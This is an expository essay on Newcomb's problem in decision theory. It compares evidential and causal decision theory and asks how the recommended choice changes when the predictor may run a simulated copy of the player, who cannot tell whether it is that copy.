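# Newcomb's problem when the player does not know whether it is the one being paid

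## Newcomb's problem and the two theories that divide over it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that holds $1,000. Before the player chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the player to take both. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

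Most writers on the problem assume that the player knows its own choice decides how much money it gets. The player can't be sure of this if the predictor forecasts the choice by running a copy of the player, because the player may be that copy. Whether this changes the right choice depends partly on one's view of the original problem, to which two theories give opposite answers.

### The order of events

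Nozick imagined a being with a long record of correct forecasts about the player and many other people. He gave no figure for its accuracy and wrote only that the player has "enormous confidence" in it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) notes that both boxes were opaque in his original version. Most later writers make the $1,000 box transparent, which is easier to picture and does not affect the structure of the problem.

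Nozick came back to the problem in 1974, when Martin Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, gave him the space of a *Scientific American* column to respond to readers' letters. Here the being might be a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology, and who measures the player's brain before making a forecast. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out the sequence as a procedure that someone could actually carry out:

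1. The predictor examines the player, and perhaps looks into the player's history.
2. The predictor forecasts whether the player will take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).
3. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it has forecast one-boxing, and leaves the box empty if it has forecast two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents after this.
4. The player, who knows the whole arrangement but not the forecast, thinks the matter over and chooses.
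5. The player receives whatever is in the box or boxes it takes.

The player has ample time to think at the fourth step, and Neal treats this as crucial. Thinking can influence the forecast only if it happens before the predictor fills the box.

There are four possible payments:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
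| Player two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. Yet if the predictor is right, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 (top left) and a two-boxer gets $1,000 (bottom right). Nozick counted the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve this conflict. Eighty-nine favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that such a predictor cannot exist.

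### What evidential decision theory recommends

Under both theories, the player should choose the act with the highest expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities that the player would have after learning that it had performed the act. One-boxing is evidence that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and so it is evidence of a full box. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time and that the player cares only about money, with each extra dollar worth as much as the last. The expected values are then:

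- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin.

For this calculation, "right 90% of the time" must mean that the predictor is right about 90% of the players who one-box and 90% of those who two-box. An overall success rate of 90% is not enough. If nine players in ten took both boxes, a predictor could reach that rate by forecasting two-boxing for everybody, and the forecast would not depend on the individual player.

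How good does the predictor have to be? Write R for its accuracy. EDT favours one-boxing when

R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000, so the condition becomes R × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is accurate enough, because the possible prize is a thousand times larger than the sure $1,000. If the prize were only ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.55.

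Nozick thought opinions would divide only if the predictor were almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would still take only one. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner calculated that taking one box has the higher expected payoff once the accuracy exceeds 0.5005, and they concluded that there was no puzzle. EDT likewise recommends taking one box at any accuracy above that threshold.

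### What causal decision theory recommends

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the player to choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. By the time the player chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or it is not, and nothing the player does can alter that. CDT therefore uses the same probability of a full box for both acts. If that probability is q, the expected values are:

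- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

A player who thinks the box is 90% likely to be full compares $900,000 with $901,000, and one who is sure it is empty compares $0 with $1,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of q, regardless of the predictor's accuracy, so CDT has no threshold like EDT's.

This is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. Such arguments can go badly wrong, even though they sound safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing.

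Dominance is reliable only when the states of the world are independent of the acts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between the two theories to the meaning of "independent". EDT requires probabilistic independence, which means that learning which act the player performs does not change the probability of the states. CDT requires only that the act does not causally influence them. Passing the exam is not independent of studying in either sense, so both theories tell the student to study. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the player's choice, so CDT accepts dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem and EDT rejects it.

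Nozick gave an example to show that causal influence is what matters. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and people who inherit the gene also inherit a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The man slightly prefers becoming an academic to becoming a professional baseball player. Choosing baseball would be evidence that T is his father, but Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason this way, since a choice of career cannot change who the man's father is. He also warned against relying too heavily on the comparison with Newcomb's problem, because whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult may be a reason to decide them differently.

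Other philosophers built a general theory on this idea. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would obtain if the player were to perform the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news from its effectiveness in getting the player what it wants. One-boxing is very good news because it indicates a full box, but according to CDT it is still $1,000 worse than two-boxing.

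The most common complaint about CDT is that one-boxers end up with more money, which its defenders accept. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are generally richer than economy passengers, but not because of their tickets. One-boxers who won a million had a full box in front of them before they chose, and would have won $1,000 more by taking both. The same textbook describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the player to do well. The friend would advise two-boxing whether the box was full or empty, so the player knows the advice without hearing it.

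These replies answer the complaint only as it applies to the act itself. It still pays to be the kind of player that one-boxes, because the predictor responds to what kind of player it faces.

### Judging a policy in advance

A policy is a rule that gives the player's act, or the probability of each act, for every possible input. An input is whatever the player sees or learns before it chooses. The standard problem has only one input, an opaque box next to a transparent one with $1,000 in it, so a policy is a single number, the probability of one-boxing. If both boxes were transparent, there would be two possible inputs, and a policy would have to cover both. One such policy is to take one box on seeing the million and both boxes otherwise.

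Judging a policy in advance means working out its expected payment before the player has received any input. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe this as asking what the player would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. For a predictor that is 75% accurate, they find that a policy of one-boxing has an expected payment of $750,000, against $251,000 for two-boxing. With a 90% predictor the figures are $900,000 and $101,000, the same as in the EDT calculation. In both calculations the probability of a full box varies with what the player does.

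Policies that leave the choice to chance need an extra rule, because the predictor has to respond to them somehow. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the player will randomise. Neal considers this an unmotivated restriction, and mentions an alternative from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the predictor forecasts that the player will one-box with probability p, it fills the opaque box with probability p. Provided that the forecast of p is correct, the expected payment is

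p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

The first term is the money from the opaque box, which the player always takes. The second is the money from the transparent box, which the player takes only when it two-boxes. The total rises steadily with p, so the best policy to choose in advance is to one-box for certain. A CDT player already facing the boxes treats the first term as fixed. It sets p to zero because it can influence only the second term.

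One-boxing is the best policy in advance only if players with different policies tend to face different forecasts. The verdict also depends on when one judges the policy and by which theory. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that relies on the player's DNA at birth. Nothing the player later resolves to do can influence that forecast, so CDT would recommend two-boxing even to someone planning decades ahead. Cooper and colleagues avoid this result by judging policies as EDT does, which requires only that the policy be evidence about the forecast.

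CDT allows a player to influence the examination if it has the chance. Some of the people who wrote to Gardner planned to do this by trying to decide on one box while the predictor could still notice, and several hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more consistent position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. A defender of CDT can therefore agree that one-boxing is the best policy to adopt in advance and still recommend two-boxing to a player whose box the predictor has already filled.

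### Self-locating credence

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The player in the standard problem has some credence that the opaque box is full, which is a belief about what the world is like. People can also be unsure of their own place in the world, even when they know every other relevant fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the idea with a story from the philosopher John Perry. Perry was following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the counter, but he never caught up with anyone. He had known from the start that somebody's sack was leaking. He finally realised that he was that shopper, and this made him stop and rearrange the sack in his cart.

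In another of Perry's examples, a man with amnesia is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a detailed account of the building and even a biography of himself, but he still does not know who or where he is, because he cannot tell that the biography is about him or which part of the building he is in.

A self-locating credence measures this sort of uncertainty. If the library had two identical aisles and the man had no clue which one he was in, he might give each a probability of one half. A more detailed map would not help him. For a player in Newcomb's problem, the corresponding credence is the probability it assigns to being one instance of itself rather than another. Nozick's version contains only one instance of the player, so the player can be certain that it is the one that gets the money.

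## What the player knows in the standard problem

The player in the standard problem is certain of the amounts of money and three other things. The player itself will receive whatever is in the boxes it takes. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. The prediction matches the player's choice with a known probability, whatever else the player knows about itself. The arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing depend on different parts of this knowledge, so removing one part can reverse one theory's recommendation without changing the other's.

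### Payment, timing and accuracy

The player is confident in the forecast because of the being's record. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) specified that the being has never, as far as the player knows, been wrong about the player and has often been right about other people, "many of whom are similar to you".

Neal replaces this kind of description with a list of thirteen conditions, lettered (a) to (m). Four of them cover most of what the player knows:

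- **(e)** Once the predictor has acted on its forecast, nobody can change what is in the opaque box.
- **(f)** The player deliberates only after this.
- **(j)** The player believes that it knows everything about the set-up, including the predictor's accuracy R, but not the forecast itself. Its evidence is strong enough for it to ignore the possibility of a mistake.
- **(k)** Nothing the player knows should rationally change its probability that the forecast is correct, given the act it chooses.

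Conditions (e) and (f) fix the timing. The player is certain about payment because of condition (j) and condition (h), under which players receive the money in the boxes they take. If the predictor runs a copy of the player, this certainty is the first thing the player loses. Neal leaves open whether running a copy violates (j).

Accuracy is the business of condition (k). Write C for the event that the forecast is correct, A₁ and A₂ for taking one box and two, and B for everything the player knows. The condition is then

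Pr(C | A₁ and B) = Pr(C | A₂ and B) = R.

B includes many facts about the player, such as where it lives, whether it has a headache, and which way it is leaning. The equation has to hold given all of them. This requires more than a good record of predicting past players, because a player might reasonably think that the record does not apply to someone like itself. This worry shrinks as the accuracy rises, because it is easier to believe that one belongs to an unusual tenth of the population than to an unusual ten-thousandth.

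In 2018 the philosopher James Joyce published a shorter list of five conditions. According to Neal, three of them match his own conditions on how the predictor fills the boxes, on its accuracy, and on the player's freedom to reconsider. The other two concern the player's brain. The first is that each act has a corresponding type of brain state, and the player is certain that it will perform the act if and only if it was in that state earlier. Gallow quotes this condition in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the collection in which Joyce's list appeared. The second is that the forecast correlates with the earlier state. Neal thinks this restricts the predictor too much, since it might base its forecast on a player's age, school grades or place of birth. But Joyce's conditions explain why the choice is evidence about the forecast, which Neal's simply require. The choice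 reveals the earlier brain state, which correlates with the forecast.

### What each argument depends on

| What the player is certain of | Neal's conditions | Dominance argument for two-boxing | EDT calculation for one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives what is in the boxes it takes | (h), (j) | Required | Required |
| The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty | (e), (f) | Required | Not required |
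| The forecast matches its choice with probability R, whatever else it knows | (k) | Not required | Required |

The dominance argument needs the timing because it holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. The predictor's accuracy does not enter.

For EDT, by contrast, the predictor's accuracy matters and the timing of its prediction does not. If the predictor watched the player choose and misread the choice one time in ten, the expected values would still be $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

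Reuben Stern, another contributor to the 2018 collection, suggested that the dispute between the theories depends on the nature of choice, particularly whether people can choose in a way that nobody can predict. Gallow replies that predictability matters only to EDT. An EDT player will also two-box if it thinks it has an unpredictable way of choosing, but a CDT player two-boxes whether or not anyone can predict its choice.

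EDT can tolerate large departures from condition (k). Let a be the probability that the box is full if the player takes one box, and b the probability that it is full if the player takes both. EDT recommends one-boxing when

a × $1,000,000 > b × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which simplifies to a − b > 0.001. The threshold of R > 0.5005 is the special case in which a = R and b = 1 − R.

In one of Neal's numerical examples, condition (k) fails but EDT still recommends one-boxing. A predictor sorts people into two groups and is right 70% of the time overall. A player knows that it belongs to the smaller group, which contains a fifth of the population, and has prior opinions about how each group tends to choose. It calculates that the prediction is correct with probability 0.769 if it one-boxes and 0.287 if it two-boxes. So a is 0.769 and b is 0.713, which gives one-boxing an expected advantage of $55,000.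 The advantage would be $399,000 if the 70% accuracy applied to this player.

The gap can also disappear. Suppose that every player randomizes its choice, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart will be right 80% of the time by predicting one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. A player who has settled on 0.8 can infer that its box is full, whatever the outcome of the draw. EDT then recommends taking both boxes.

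### Players whose choice tells them nothing

A player who has never heard of the predictor finds two boxes in a room, one open with $1,000 in it and one closed, and a notice that it may take either the closed box or both. Nothing the player knows connects its choice with what is in the closed box. So a equals b, and under either EDT or CDT, it should take both boxes.

Now suppose that a predictor has examined this player and many others like it unnoticed, and correctly predicts the choices of 90% of those who take one box and 90% of those who take two. Some players will leave the $1,000 behind because they suspect a trick or do not want to look greedy. These players get $900,000 on average, and the others get $101,000.

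Few people would say that unaware players who took both boxes chose badly, given what they knew. This is a problem for any argument against CDT that rests only on one-boxers being richer, since they are richer here too. A defender of EDT can answer that the standard player has the information the unaware player lacked and ought to use it. This is reasonable, but it moves the argument from who ends up with more money back to how a player should use evidence about a box it can no longer affect.

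Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), who favour one-boxing in the standard problem, discuss a similar case in *The philosopher's paradox*. They object that the dominance argument would apply just as well to someone who had never met a predictor and simply found herself in front of two boxes. They also imagine a contestant who falls ill just before a game show, so a friend, about whom the predictor made no forecast, plays in her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes and hope that the contestant was a firm one-boxer.

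They think the original contestant's position is different because her psychological make-up helps cause both the forecast and her choice. They compare her choice to the follow-through of a golf swing, which comes after the ball has gone and so cannot affect the shot. Yet a golfer who plans to stop swinging at the moment of impact will keep hitting bad shots. A defender of CDT can accept this as advice on preparing for the predictor's interview, but a player in front of the boxes is more like a golfer whose ball is already in the air, because the prediction has already been made.

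The same paper opens with a story about two contestants, a single parent of three and a graduate student in philosophy. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed them both. The parent takes only the opaque box and wins the million, while the student's classmates scoff at the decision. The student then mentions that Cassandra asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

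Neal points out that the student in the joke, which mocks two-boxers, is not facing Newcomb's problem. She knows what Cassandra asked and what philosophy students tend to do, so she can infer before she chooses that the box is empty. She is practically in the position of a player whose boxes are both transparent. Both a and b are close to zero, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take the $1,000.

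Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has only just begun her course, after a career in military intelligence, and has no idea what philosophers think about the problem. If she regards herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of how the others choose, and so of what Cassandra forecast, which makes the case a Newcomb problem again. But if she thinks her unusual career sets her apart, the case is still not a Newcomb problem, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

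José Luis Bermúdez thinks that realistic cases never qualify because the player can learn too much. As Gallow explains his view, a real player can collect all the readily available information about the forecast before choosing, and its choice then gives it no new information about the forecast. Neal answers that the predictor can keep its method secret, or can sort people by features they do not know they have, such as brain volume or a gene variant. If the player has no evidence about its own category beyond how common each one is, it can know how the predictor treats every category and still satisfy condition (k). The player's private thoughts are harder to deal with, because a player who thinks of a seemingly new argument for two-boxing may well doubt that the predictor foresaw it.

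### A predictor that may not have moved yet

The player can also be uncertain about the timing. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes a predictor that works in one of two ways. It may have already made its forecast and filled the box accordingly, as in the standard problem. Or it may wait to see what the player takes, and put in the million only if the player has taken just the one box. In cases like this, the predictor moves first about half the time. The paper's case also includes a second predictor, which is left out at first to make the case easier to follow.

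Write c for the player's credence that the predictor will move after it does, and q for the probability that the box is full if the predictor has already moved. CDT then compares:

- One-boxing: c × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: c × $1,000 + (1 − c) × (q × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The terms containing q cancel. One-boxing is better by c × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive when c is greater than 0.001. If the predictor moves second half of the time, CDT recommends one-boxing, with an expected advantage of $499,000.

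So a CDT player will two-box only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the predictor has finished with the box. This explains why condition (j) has the player ignore the possibility of a mistake. A CDT player would one-box if it saw a 1 in 500 chance that the box had a hidden trapdoor through which the million would drop if the player took both boxes.

Bostrom then adds a second predictor, called the Metapredictor, which has an excellent record of predicting both the player and the first predictor. It tells the player that either the player will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or the player will take one box and the first predictor has already moved.

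EDT has no difficulty with this. If the player takes both boxes, the predictor will see this and leave the opaque box empty, so two-boxing is worth $1,000. If the player takes one box, the predictor has already moved and has probably forecast correctly, so one-boxing is worth $900,000 at 90% accuracy.

For a CDT player, however, the credence c depends on what it expects itself to do. Let p be its probability that it will one-box. If it trusts the Metapredictor completely, c equals 1 − p, and one-boxing is better as long as p is below 0.999. A player inclined to take both boxes therefore believes that the predictor has yet to move, and that it can cause the million to be there by taking only one. But once it is almost sure that it will one-box, it must believe that the predictor has already moved, so taking both boxes would gain it an extra $1,000. Either decision gives the player a reason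 to change its mind. The two acts have equal expected value only when it is exactly 99.9% sure that it will one-box.

Joyce's advice for this sort of instability is to deliberate until the options look equally good and then "pick" one without further weighing. Gallow illustrates this with a player who must drink one of two vials, when an evil genius has poisoned the one she expected the player to choose. As soon as the player leans towards the left vial, the right one looks safer, so the player should deliberate until the two look equally good and then pick. In the Meta-Newcomb problem, the player would stop at 99.9% and pick. Gallow objects that, under the same theory, the player should pay to stop its future self from picking between the vials, since such picks tend to end in poison, yet may pick between them now.

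### Whether the problem is underspecified

Some writers think the argument over Newcomb's problem has lasted so long because nobody has stated the problem exactly. Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, took "highly accurate" to mean that the predictor is nearly always right overall. Evidential decision theory (EDT) needs separate accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers, so Levi concluded that the solution is indeterminate.

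Neal replies to Levi that one can require the same accuracy for both kinds of player. This accuracy measures the predictor's skill and does not depend on how popular each act is. The reply works, but it adds an assumption to Nozick's description, in which the player has only a general confidence that the being's forecast will be correct.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxers' game, the player sets the probability of each choice, and the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given the choice. In the two-boxers' game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the player sets the probability of each choice regardless of the forecast. Each game has a single correct answer. They say the problem "is not properly posed" because it does not specify which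 game is being played.

They also prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose that half of all players one-box and that the predictor is right about 90% of each kind. Then 90% of the players with a one-box forecast take one box, compared with 10% of those with a two-box forecast, so the choice is not independent of the forecast. More generally, for a predictor with accuracy α, independence would require

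α / (1 − α) = (1 − α) / α,

which is true only when α is one half. The one exception is a player who is certain to choose a particular way. Since the conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, Wolpert and Benford call the perfect predictor a red herring. Time does not appear in their equations either, so they hold that nothing changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice.

Neal objects that the game assigned to two-boxers omits the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers need only hold that the choice and the prediction are causally independent, so they can accept that the two are correlated, perhaps because of shared causes.

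Wolpert and Benford avoid causation because they consider it controversial, but they seem unable to state the two-boxers' actual position without it. Their claim about time shows the difficulty. In Bostrom's version, before the Metapredictor speaks, a CDT player who is sure that the predictor has moved gives the opposite answer to one who is sure that it has not.

Newcomb's problem is loosely defined, and Gallow found that the contributors to the 2018 collection were not all writing about the same problem. Bermúdez counts a case as Newcomb's problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the player should regard one-boxing as causing the forecast, in which case both theories recommend taking one box. Gallow attributes the differences partly to the contributors' purposes. Joyce wants to know which theory of choice is correct, whereas Price and Liu want to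 know what causation is.

### Why the player has to be certain

A player's doubts make it harder to compare the two theories. An experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal discusses, illustrates this. In 1992 they told 40 people that a computer program had studied their earlier answers and predicted their next choice. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. They said that 92% of the participants who had taken only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. Sixty-five per cent of the 40 chose one box.

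Most of them may have been reasoning as EDT recommends, but CDT could also explain their choice. With these prizes, EDT requires a gap of only 20/250, or 0.08, between the two probabilities of a full box, and the gap they heard about was 0.75. The threshold for CDT is also 0.08, so anyone who saw more than an 8% chance that the program could still change its guess after they chose had a causal reason to take one box. Shafir and Tversky evidently anticipated this suspicion, because they had people tell the experimenter their choice before pressing the key that revealed the points. Neal adds that the program did not exist, that only about a dollar was at stake, and that there is no way to tell whether people thought the program's record applied to them.

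Stipulating certainty rules out these other explanations. A player who is sure that the predictor has finished cannot one-box in the hope of influencing the box's contents, and a player who accepts condition (k) cannot two-box because it considers itself an exception. If two such players want only to get as much money as possible and still choose differently, they must disagree about whether good news about the box is a reason to take only one.

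## A predictor that runs a copy of the player

Nozick described the predictor's record but not its method. The predictor might run a copy of the player and see what the copy chooses. A player who knows this can't be certain that it is the paid player rather than the copy. If it is the copy, the predictor has not yet filled the opaque box, and the player's choice will causally affect what goes into it. This gives causal decision theory a reason to recommend one-boxing.

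### How the copying would work

Neal sets out the procedure for a human player:

1. The predictor measures the player's brain and body in great detail in an examination room.
2. It runs a copy of the player on a powerful computer, inside a simulation of the room where the player is about to deliberate. The simulation runs faster than real life, so the copy finishes first.
3. The copy thinks the matter over and takes one simulated box or two.
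4. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box if the copy took one box, and leaves it empty if the copy took both.
5. The paid player enters the real room, thinks the matter over, and receives whatever is in the boxes it takes.

The predictor has to simulate the room because small events there, such as a pencil breaking halfway through a calculation, can change a person's mind. It must also seal the real room off from the outside world, or things could happen to the paid player that did not happen to the copy.

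Nobody can do this to a person today, and it may be impossible. Under classical physics, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule without disturbing the player, then calculate everything that followed. But the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics implies that nobody can duplicate the player's quantum state without disturbing it, which rules out a perfect copy. An imperfect copy might be good enough if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to the player. He thinks that, for some players, this being would still have a significant chance of choosing differently.

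Programs are much easier to copy than people, because digital computers are designed to allow it. If the program's surroundings are artificial too, the predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and forecast the choice perfectly. Neal does not count this as the standard problem, which is about people, and he is unsure whether the right choice would be the same. One complication is whether two identical runs of a program involve two conscious beings or only one. If they involve two, a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors might also be running two beings.

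### Whether an accurate forecast requires a copy

If the predictor can predict the player's choice without running a copy, the player has no reason to doubt that it is the one being paid. In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor has to run a copy. He imagines a player whose thoughts drift from the predictor to Andrew, a patronising counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once told him off for hiding candy bars. On a whim, the player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar". The total is 27, an odd number, and one-boxing seems an odd thing to do, so he takes one box.

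To forecast this choice, the predictor would have to know about the camp and know that the player would think of it at that moment. The player could base its choice on any other detail of its mind, so Aaronson concludes that anyone who can reliably forecast the choice can forecast everything else about the player. He calls the forecasting problem "you-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would solve every other problem in the class. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a predictor this good is running another instance of the player.

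Some of Aaronson's readers thought a cruder forecast might be enough. One, signing as Wolfgang, pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the player takes, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the player could base the choice on whatever memories or feelings it liked. Another reader, Cheshire Cat, doubted this, because people have limited powers of computation and can't make a decision depend on just anything. Aaronson then argued more carefully that the predictor must be able to forecast the choice and anything else that might affect it, and that this creates a second instance of the player, at least for the moment of choosing.

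How much the predictor has to simulate therefore depends on the player. Someone who decides by counting letters in childhood memories is harder to forecast than someone who has accepted a persuasive argument for one-boxing. Wolfgang pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous and everybody accepted it, the predictor would only need to check whether a player knew it. It would then fill nearly every box without running any copies, so players would do better to take both boxes.

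Wolfgang is right that a predictor might have a long record of success because most players are easy to forecast. Before inferring that it runs copies of players, a player would want to know how well it predicts people who choose on a whim.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, makes a similar argument, which he arrived at independently. About twenty years earlier, he had written a paper on the idea that the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. He argues that at least some players must be hard to predict, since any part of a person's memory can affect what the person does. He says anyone who thinks a predictor could be almost perfect without either an accurate simulation or backward causation should give at least a hint of how it would work.

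The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* adds that if the predictor could not follow some process in the player's head, the player could use that process to choose "at random" and defeat the forecast. This only shows that a player could beat a cruder predictor, and few players may try. But the argument becomes stronger as the predictor's accuracy rises. In his later paper, Neal has in mind an accuracy of about 99.99%, which means the predictor can be wrong about only one player in ten thousand.

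### What the two theories recommend

Suppose that the predictor runs one copy and that the player has no evidence about which instance it is. It gives each possibility a credence of one half. Suppose also that it wants the paid player to get as much money as possible, whichever instance it turns out to be. Neal distinguishes four states of the world, according to which instance the player is and what the other instance does. The amounts in the table are what the paid player receives:

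| The player is | The other instance | If the player one-boxes | If the player two-boxes | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the paid player | one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| the paid player | two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| the copy | one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| the copy | two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The first two rows are the standard problem, in which two-boxing always pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. In the last two rows, the player's choice determines whether the million goes into the box, and the paid player decides separately whether to take the extra $1,000. Neither act does better in every state, so the dominance argument for two-boxing fails.

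The advantage of one-boxing depends on which instance the player is, but not on what the other instance does. CDT can therefore calculate the expected advantage without estimating how the other instance will choose:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues also give a difference of $499,500. The player does need a probability for the other instance's choice to find the value of each act separately. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses one half, which makes one-boxing worth $750,250 and two-boxing worth $250,750.

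EDT also takes account of what the player's choice indicates about the other instance. Let R be the probability that the two instances choose alike, which here is the accuracy of the forecast. If the player one-boxes, the other instance one-boxes with probability R, whichever of the two the player is. The four states then have probabilities R/2, (1 − R)/2, R/2 and (1 − R)/2, in the order of the table. If the player two-boxes, R and 1 − R change places. The expected values are:

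- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − R)/2 × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

The terms containing $1,001,000 cancel, and one-boxing is better by R × $999,000. With a 90% accurate predictor (R = 0.9), one-boxing is worth $950,050 and two-boxing is worth $50,950. EDT no longer has a threshold of 0.5005, because one-boxing is better at any accuracy above zero.

When the accuracy is close to one, CDT's figure is about half of EDT's. Neal explains that $499,500 is the benefit of one-boxing each time a player faces the boxes. This happens twice, once to the copy and once to the paid player, so if both one-box instead of two-boxing, the total benefit is $999,000. Under CDT, the player counts only the effects of its own choice, whereas under EDT it also counts the other instance's choice as good news.

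EDT's figure can be split into these two parts:

R × $999,000 = $499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500.

The first part is the figure CDT gives. In the second, 2R − 1 is how much more likely the other instance is to one-box if the player one-boxes than if it two-boxes, and $499,500 is the average value to the paid player of the other instance one-boxing. If R is one half, the player's choice gives no evidence about the other instance's choice, so the second part is zero and the two theories give the same figure.

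Cooper and colleagues also contrast the copy argument with some other attempts to justify one-boxing on causal grounds. In some of these, the player chooses an abstract fact about what it does, and this fact influences both the forecast and the final choice. In the copy argument, the player influences either the forecast or the final choice, but never both, and it does not know which.

Neal's table assumes that the predictor always fills the box as the copy's choice requires, so any error comes from the two instances choosing differently. In a footnote to the 2006 paper, Neal mentions another source of error, a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after an accurate simulation. If the instances always choose alike but the assistant makes a mistake one time in ten, a copy that one-boxes raises the probability of a full box only from 0.1 to 0.9. CDT's advantage for one-boxing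 falls to 0.5 × $800,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $399,500. EDT's advantage is twice that, $799,000, the same as in the standard problem. CDT now recommends one-boxing only if the box is filled correctly more than 50.05% of the time, which is EDT's threshold in the standard problem.

### How small a chance is enough

The player does not need to think that it is as likely to be the copy as the paid player. Write c for its credence that it is the copy, and assume again that the predictor fills the box without mistakes. CDT recommends one-boxing when

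c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which simplifies to c × $1,001,000 > $1,000, or c > 1/1,001. So a player who sees slightly more than a 0.1% chance of being the copy should take one box. If the prize were only ten times larger than the sure amount, the credence would have to be above 1/11.

This threshold is almost the same as the 1 in 1,000 for a predictor that may not have moved yet, as in Bostrom's case before the Metapredictor speaks. It differs slightly because a copy's $1,000 is only simulated. A copy that takes both boxes loses the million for the paid player and gains nothing, while a player who takes both boxes before Bostrom's predictor has moved loses the million but keeps the $1,000.

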